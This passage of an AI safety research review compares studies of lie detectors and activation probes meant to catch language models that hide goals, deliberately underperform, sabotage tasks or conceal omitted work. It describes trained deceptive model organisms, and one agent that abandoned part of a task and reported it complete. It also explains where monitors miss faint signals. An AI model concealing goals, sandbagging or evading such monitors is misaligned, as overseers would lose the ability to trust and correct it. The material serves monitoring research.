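### An experiment that would decide

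The direct test is to measure behaviour and monitor recall on the same scale of strength. Researchers could add a concept at strengths from zero up to its normal level and record two curves: the probability $B(s)$ that the model misbehaves at strength $s$, and the monitor's recall $R(s)$ at a fixed false positive rate. If a share $f(s)$ of $N$ tasks has the concept at strength $s$, and recall at a given strength is the same whether or not the model misbehaves, the expected number of extra cases that the monitor misses is

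$$N\sum_s f(s)\,[B(s)-B(0)]\,[1-R(s)]$$

Suppose misconduct occurs in 0.1% of tasks without the concept, 0.2% at strength 0.2 and 10% at strength 0.73. The monitor in the worked example has 15% recall at strength 0.2 and 99% at 0.73. In 100,000 tasks at the lower strength, the concept causes 100 extra cases of misconduct and the monitor misses 85 of them. In 100,000 tasks at the higher strength, it causes 9,900 and the monitor misses 99. The weak concept causes far fewer cases but leaves almost as many undetected, and it would leave more if weak activations were somewhat more common than strong ones.

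*Curveball Steering* (2026) comes closest to this design. It plots a linear classifier's score and the probability of the target behaviour against steering strength for Llama-3.2-1B, a small model. To calculate recall from the scores, the researchers would also need a threshold set on harmless texts.

Researchers should take the concept's direction from different data than the probe's and inject it before the layer that the probe reads, so that the injection doesn't simply add to the probe's score. Injecting a random vector of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model rather than from the concept. Faint effects rarely show up in a few hundred responses, so researchers would have to measure behaviour from token probabilities or a very large sample.

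The same comparison should work in reverse, on natural cases that score just below the threshold. Subtracting only as much of a concept as a missed case naturally contains would show whether that amount contributed to the behaviour. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues have shown that subtracting a direction for "task badness" can reduce cheating.

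## Whether lies and hidden goals are weakly represented

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether probes can detect a model lying about a goal it has learned to hide. In June, AISI researchers reported that activation probes did poorly on such lies. In October, researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, reported near-perfect detection of one hidden goal. If models represented their lies only faintly, we would expect the first result but not the second. The comparison is useful because the two groups tested many of the same models.

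### Lies that contradict a verified belief

A false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. A model trained to deny a hidden goal may have learned to do so by reflex, without believing that the denial is false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of model organisms, models that researchers train to have a known flaw, and found limited evidence that they believed what they were meant to be hiding. One organism trained to treat every user as a woman assumed that the user was a man 23% of the time. Many organisms also start from Llama-3.3-70B, whose self-reports are unreliable. Without any special training, it admitted to each of four hidden behaviours on 17.5–20% of the questions about that behaviour, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models.

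The AISI researchers therefore trained 13 organisms of their own on those two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Each organism has one of seven hidden behaviours, such as assuming that the user is a woman, inventing citations about AI safety, or making deliberate mistakes on maths questions asked in English. To create one, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour and collected the base model's responses to about 2,000 questions. GPT-5.5 made small corrections to the responses, and the researchers then trained the model on them without the system prompt.

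The organisms discuss their hidden behaviour in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. For example, when a user asks a gender organism whether it knows their gender, it reasons that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this, then answers that it has no such information. Cooney and colleagues kept only lies for which the reasoning clearly showed the belief. They also set tasks that depended on the belief indirectly, such as translating "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where the adjective reveals the speaker's gender. The gender organisms used the intended gender in 60% of such cases with one base model and 78% with the other. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar maths questions.

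The researchers then compared four lie detectors. The Apollo probe is trained on simple factual statements paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive, and it averages its scores over the model's answer. The Did-You-Lie probe is trained on conversations in which the model answers a geography question, honestly or not, and is then asked whether it lied. It reads only the token where the model answers yes or no. The third detector uses the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions. The fourth is a language model that reads the transcript, including the reasoning.

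For the first three, the researchers set thresholds that flagged 1% of responses to Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The table compares the organisms' lies with lies that the researchers prompted ordinary models to tell.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
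| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

### How much of the fall comes from the threshold

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy on the organisms was close to the 0.5 of random guessing, but its AUROC was still well above chance. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, the best balanced accuracy that any threshold can achieve is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

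where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.91 allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.83, so the Apollo probe's 0.85 on prompted lies means that its threshold suited those texts very well. An AUROC of 0.75 allows about 0.68, but the probe achieved only 0.52 on the organisms. By this estimate, about half of the fall of 0.33 came from a worse ranking and the other half from a badly placed threshold. The split is rough, because the published figures are medians and the bell curves are an assumption.

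The Did-You-Lie probe had the same AUROC on the organisms as the Apollo probe, but its balanced accuracy was 0.65, close to the best that any threshold could give. Its advantage therefore came mostly from a threshold that carried over better to the new texts.

A better threshold would not have made either probe a good monitor. To reach 0.68 with an AUROC of 0.75, an operator would have to flag about 32% of honest answers. At a 1% false positive rate, recall would be about 9%. The threshold explains why the Apollo probe appeared to have no signal at all, but it does not explain the drop in ranking performance.

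The language model that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms. The test favoured this model, because the researchers had discarded lies for which the reasoning did not show the belief. An organism that kept its goal out of its reasoning would probably be much harder for the language model to catch.

To test whether fine-tuning had made the lies harder to detect, Cooney and colleagues gave the gender organisms' original system prompts to a Qwen model that had not been fine-tuned. The Apollo probe did poorly on this version too, with a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and an AUROC of 0.68, so its failure on this kind of lie doesn't depend on fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe did well on the prompted version, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of 0.90–0.93, so the researchers attribute its decline on the trained version to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could have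 weakened the signal or moved it to a direction the probe had not learned, and this experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### A correction to the Apollo probe's record

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reported that the Apollo probe had recall of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent threshold discrepancy in the released code. After they corrected it, recall on the roleplaying dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

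The method is to set the threshold so that 1% of harmless responses have an average token score above it. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the responses and used the 99th percentile of their scores. Suppose 98 harmless responses have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0, and two have five tokens each, all scoring 1. Only ten of the 9,810 tokens score 1, so the 99th percentile is 0. A threshold just above 0 then flags both short responses, or 2% of the total instead of the intended 1%. The error doesn't affect AUROC.

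The harmless texts in Alpaca may also be too easy a test. *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes*, a forum summary of the same work, reports that the probe's scores were far lower on Alpaca responses unrelated to deception, which suggests that it partly detects the topic of deception. An honest answer to "do you have a hidden goal?" is on that topic, so a threshold that flags 1% of recipes and summaries could flag a much larger share of such answers.

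### Larger probes on the same organisms

*Telling FIBS*, from FAR.AI, trained larger probes on much more data. Its dataset has 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the model should know is false. In about three-quarters of the transcripts, a user asks a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the reply is either true or false. The probes read six layers of the model and, in the two most powerful designs, every token of the last exchange.

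The most widely quoted result is about detecting sabotage by agents. In SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated office tasks, an agent might have to repay its user's friends after a holiday while secretly sending $5,000 to a stranger. The best probe had an AUROC of 98.7% on these tasks, compared with 97.7% for the best language model that read only the agent's actions. On another benchmark, BashArena, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. The difference was larger at a 1% false positive rate, where one probe on Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25–28 percentage points more of the steps from the start of the sabotage onwards than a Kimi K3 monitor did.

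This is weak evidence about faint concepts, because the agent's system prompt describes the secret task in detail. The prompt affects the agent's activations, and the competing monitors had no access to it. However, the probes detected more than the prompt, since about a third of the harmless steps in the Qwen3.5-397B test came from the same sabotage runs, before the agent had started on the secret task, and the probes had to score those steps lower.

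The hidden-goal experiment can be compared directly with AISI's work because seven of FAR.AI's eight organisms are AISI's own, in the version built on Qwen3.6-27B. FAR.AI trained the eighth, which recommends a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs when the system prompt says the user is an enterprise customer, and denies having this goal. The much-quoted recall of 94% at a 3% false positive rate applies only to the Bird Labs organism. It comes from comparing that organism's false denials with another organism's true denials of the same goal.

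Bird Labs is probably an easy case. FAR.AI trained it to match the full output probabilities of a model prompted to hide the goal, so its activations may resemble those of a model instructed to lie, which probes already detect well. On AISI's seven organisms, the same kind of probe had a median recall of 37% at a 2% false positive rate. That is a balanced accuracy of about 0.68, slightly above the 0.65 that AISI reported for its Did-You-Lie probe. FAR.AI also set each threshold using the organism's own honest answers, which an operator investigating an unknown goal would not have.

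The improvement in ranking is clearer. FAR.AI's median AUROC on the seven organisms was 0.94, compared with AISI's 0.75, on transcripts that still included the reasoning, where the organism states its goal. When FAR.AI removed the reasoning and added a follow-up question, the median was 0.90. The newer probes rank these lies much better but still miss most of them at a strict threshold, so the two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest.

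### What data, architecture and model size contributed

FAR.AI estimated how much of the 0.19 gap in AUROC came from the design of the probe. Its best design, the axial probe, is a small transformer that passes information between tokens and between layers. Replacing it with a linear probe on one layer lowered the median AUROC to between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on which of four deep layers the linear probe used. The design therefore accounts for 0.09 of the gap if the linear probe uses the best of those layers, and for the whole gap if it uses the worst.

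The remainder, at most about 0.11, could come from the training data or from other differences between the studies. AISI averaged results over organisms built on two Qwen models, while FAR.AI used only the newer one. For honest answers, AISI asked the organisms about things they were not hiding, such as whether they knew the user's age, while FAR.AI used their honest denials of having other organisms' goals.

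The probe's architecture mattered much less once FAR.AI added a follow-up question. Without the reasoning, the median AUROC over all eight organisms was 0.91 for the axial probe and 0.90 for an average of linear probes on six layers. The linear probes have about 31,000 parameters in total, and the axial probe has 7.6 million.

FAR.AI measured the effect of training data for sabotage only. Increasing the training set from 39,000 to 153,000 transcripts raised AUROC by 0.003–0.010 on Qwen3.5-397B, with no clear sign of levelling off. On Kimi K3, the AUROC of one type of probe rose by 0.175. The variety of the data seemed to matter less than the amount. With 39,000 transcripts, using all 28 kinds of transcript instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005.

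That last result is surprising because deception takes different forms. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* that probes improved when their training instructions targeted specific deceptive behaviours. However, when AISI trained the Apollo probe on these more varied datasets, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen3.6-27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen3.5-27B. These results show no clear general benefit from more varied training data, although neither test measured its effect on detecting hidden goals.

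All the model organisms in both studies have 27 billion parameters, so model size can't explain the gap between the results. Size does matter in other tests. AISI tested four detectors on prompted lies by 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, and all four did better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41–0.71. FAR.AI tested models developed in China on politically sensitive questions, which they sometimes answer in line with the government's position. Its probes had AUROCs of 0.61–0.80 on a model with 2 billion parameters, and at least 0.98 on every model with 9 billion or more. Small models may represent their own dishonesty more weakly, or they may not have learned that the answers are false.

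### How a follow-up question can strengthen a signal

A denial such as "I have no hidden goal" is a few ordinary words, and the model may be able to write them without strongly representing that they are false. A follow-up question makes honesty relevant to the next word. Attention can then collect evidence from the whole conversation at the token where the model answers, much as averaging over 100 tokens made a faint concept detectable in the earlier example. The probe can also read at a fixed position, so the rest of the text doesn't dilute the signal.

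FAR.AI adds a further step. Instead of letting the model answer, the researchers write "Yes." on one copy of the transcript and "No." on another, and subtract one probe score from the other. A simple model of the score shows why this helps:

$$s = b + y\,\delta + \epsilon$$

Here $b$ is a bias that depends on features of the conversation, such as its topic, $\delta$ is the strength of the signal, and $\epsilon$ is noise. The label $y$ is +1 if the written answer is a lie and −1 if it is true. After a lie, answering "Yes." to "Did you respond truthfully?" is another lie, and "No." is true. The "Yes." score minus the "No." score is then $2\delta$ plus noise, because $b$ is the same in both copies and cancels. After an honest answer, the difference is $-2\delta$ plus noise.

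Suppose the signal is 0.5, the bias varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.7.

| Score used | AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes." only | 0.63 | 3% |
| "Yes." minus "No." | 0.92 | 38% |

The signal was equally weak in both rows. The subtraction removed the interference that the two copies shared, which would be impossible with a single score unless the bias were known.

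There is good but indirect evidence that follow-up questions help. On the prompted gender lies, the Did-You-Lie probe had an AUROC of at least 0.90 and the Apollo probe had 0.68, but the two probes were also trained on different data. In FAR.AI's test on political questions, every probe on the larger Qwen models did better with a follow-up question and subtraction than without them.

The wording of the question can matter too. Changing the question changed a probe's AUROC on SHADE-Arena by up to 0.33 on the smallest Qwen model, but by at most 0.06 on the Qwen models with 9 billion or more parameters. For agents, "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" gave the highest AUROC in 40 of 48 combinations of agent, probe and benchmark. An operator can't always ask such a specific question, because it requires some idea of what the agent might be hiding.

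A strong score after a follow-up question doesn't show that the concept was strongly represented when the model first lied. The model may not compute that its answer was false until someone asks. This makes little difference for monitoring, because the operator can ask after every action. For the debate about weak concepts, it means that a signal can be faint at one point and clear a few tokens later.

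### Omissions and evasions

All of these probes have a narrow target. *Telling FIBS* defines a knowing falsehood as a response containing at least one statement that the model believes to be false. The definition covers neither intentions nor true statements that mislead. A probe for knowing falsehoods can therefore work correctly and still give a low score to a report that misleads using only true statements.

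*AgentDecept* tested nine models on everyday tasks in simulated apps, under pressures such as a conflicting order from an authority or a corrupted file. A judge model compared the agents' reports with records of what they had done and sorted deception into three types. Falsification is a claim that the record contradicts. Concealment is omitting a known, important fact from a report that implies it is complete. Equivocation is being evasive about a problem the agent had seen, or downplaying it.

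Of the 414 deceptive runs that the judge could classify, 343 involved falsification, 69 concealment and two equivocation. In one case of concealment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was supposed to add songs to a playlist and remove others. It abandoned the removals after receiving a notice that threatened its future eligibility, marked the task as complete and reported only the additions.

The study provides almost no evidence on whether probes can detect concealment, because 37 of the 39 deceptive runs in its probe test were falsification. Adding the other two probes to the falsification probe made detection worse. At a false positive rate of 5%, the falsification probe alone caught all 37 falsification runs, while the three probes together caught 29 of the 39 deceptive runs. With three probes, each harmless turn has three chances to set off a false alarm, so the thresholds have to be stricter.

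The activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash, not the Gemini agents, so they can show what a reader could infer from the text but not whether an agent internally represented its report as deceptive.

Concealment plausibly produces a genuinely weak signal, because no token states the missing fact and the remaining statements can all be true. This fits the earlier finding that lie detectors did poorly on unprompted lies, which mostly misled without a blatant falsehood. A follow-up question may also help here, because it turns an omission into a claim. If the model left out part of a task and the operator asks "Did you do everything the user requested?", the answer "Yes." is false. FAR.AI's agent test already works this way. A secret bank transfer is an action, so it can't be true or false, but the answer "No." to "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" can be.

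FAR.AI's follow-up dataset, *SynthDeception* (2026), covers realistic agent tasks in several fields, whereas the original training data came largely from simple, artificial settings. The new scenarios are all synthetic, so they still don't show how well the probes would detect deception that arises in ordinary use.

### Awareness that a model does not mention

Models can also leave something unsaid without being asked to hide it. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in the audit that used natural language autoencoders to find unspoken awareness of being tested. In such cases the model makes no claim about being tested, so an ordinary lie detector has nothing to score.

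The concept was probably not very faint in the cases the audit found. An autoencoder learns to describe an activation well enough to rebuild it from the description. Leaving out a faint concept adds little error, so descriptions are more likely to include strong ones. In a layer where 100 concepts are active at strength 1, omitting another concept at strength 0.5 adds an error of only about 0.25% of the activation's squared length. The method therefore provides good evidence that unspoken awareness can be readable, but no estimate of how often it is present but too weak to appear in the description.

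### Faint, misread or absent

A low score for a lie can mean that the signal was faint, that the probe misread it, or that the model did not believe the opposite of what it said. FAR.AI tried three ways of reading the same denials, so its results allow a comparison between these explanations. The first was the axial probe. The second was an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about activations, which FAR.AI asked whether the assistant had been truthful. The third was the organism's self-report, measured by how probable an admission was compared with a denial. All three used the follow-up question and left out the original reasoning.

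| Hidden behaviour | AUROC of the probe | Recall of the probe | Recall of the oracle | Recall of self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends Bird Labs | 1.00 | 94% | 99% | 89% |
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 50% | 42% | 35% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% | 92% | 74% |
| Praises apparent Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% | 13% | 7% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 37% | 31% | 28% |
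| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 25% | 88% | 61% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 17% | 44% | 43% |
| Underperforms at maths in English | 0.63 | 5% | 6% | 6% |

Recall is for a threshold that flags at most 2% of the organism's honest answers.

The gender organisms are the clearest cases of misreading. The probe caught 25% of the lies about a male user, while the oracle caught 88% and a self-report based on the organism's answer probabilities caught 61%. The signal was strong enough for two other methods to detect, so weakness can't explain the probe's low recall. The oracle had an advantage because it read all 64 layers and every token, while the probe read six layers and the last exchange, but the self-report used only the probabilities of two answers.

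Other evidence also suggests that missed detections come from misreading the activations rather than from a weak signal. On political questions, every type of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on Kimi K3 when FAR.AI subtracted the two answer scores. When it used only the score for "Yes.", with a threshold set on its training data, the axial probe caught all the deceptive answers and the linear probes caught 17%. A signal that one probe detects every time isn't faint in the activations, although it can be faint along the direction another probe reads.

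The maths organism is different because all three methods caught almost none of its lies. In its reasoning, it tends to write that it is "trained to underperform", whereas other organisms state their behaviour or knowledge directly. The FAR.AI researchers suspect that it doesn't fully believe it has a hidden goal. When they showed it one of its own deliberate mistakes before asking about the goal, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93, which they take to mean that the example activated the belief.

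A contradiction in the text could also explain that experiment's result. A wrong answer followed by a denial of underperforming is the kind of falsehood the probe was trained on, and the honest comparison transcripts contained no such contradiction. The probe also did poorly on the maths organism, with an AUROC of 0.70, when it was run on transcripts that still included the reasoning about the hidden goal. Stating the goal explicitly should have strengthened a faint belief, so either the probe misclassifies this kind of statement or the model doesn't represent its denial as false.

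Bird Labs provides better evidence that a belief can be present in one situation and absent in another. The organism has the goal only when its system prompt names an enterprise customer. When one word is changed so that the prompt names a free user, its denial of the goal becomes roughly true, and the probe's recall falls from 94% to 2%. The probe's scores therefore seem to depend on what the model believes in the current conversation. But the AUROC for free users was still 0.75, so something besides lying also raises the scores, perhaps the topic of the question. The same effect could explain part of the AUROCs of 0.63–0.94 on the other organisms, which have no such control.

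Beliefs can also change under pressure. Researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog treat an answer as a possible lie if it contradicts what the model said when asked neutrally, and then have a judge model review it. The neutral question shows what the model believes in an ordinary conversation, but the model may believe something else during a roleplay. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked models from four families to speak as a European scholar in 1500. The models endorsed 41–89% of that period's false beliefs, compared with 3–6% normally, and truth probes on their activations also shifted towards "true". A lie detector based on such a probe would not flag these answers, but they would be missed lies only if the model still held its usual belief.

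Ghosh also removed the directions that the truth probes use, but this reduced the persona's effect by only 0–13%. The probes therefore tracked the change in the answers without detecting most of what caused it. This result applies only to linear probes, and Ghosh is less sure of the mechanism than of the effect.

Neither AISI nor FAR.AI can estimate how many lies are too weakly represented to detect, because both selected their cases. They kept hidden-goal lies only when the written reasoning showed the goal. In the political test, FAR.AI used only answers that its judge considered clearly deceptive or clearly truthful, which excluded 81–92% of them. This selection would have left out lies with little trace in the model's reasoning and answers that were only slightly slanted. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is circular, because researchers must first detect a model's belief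 in some other way to prove that it is lying. Tasks like the French translation partly avoid this problem, because the model's behaviour can reveal a belief even when its reasoning never mentions it.
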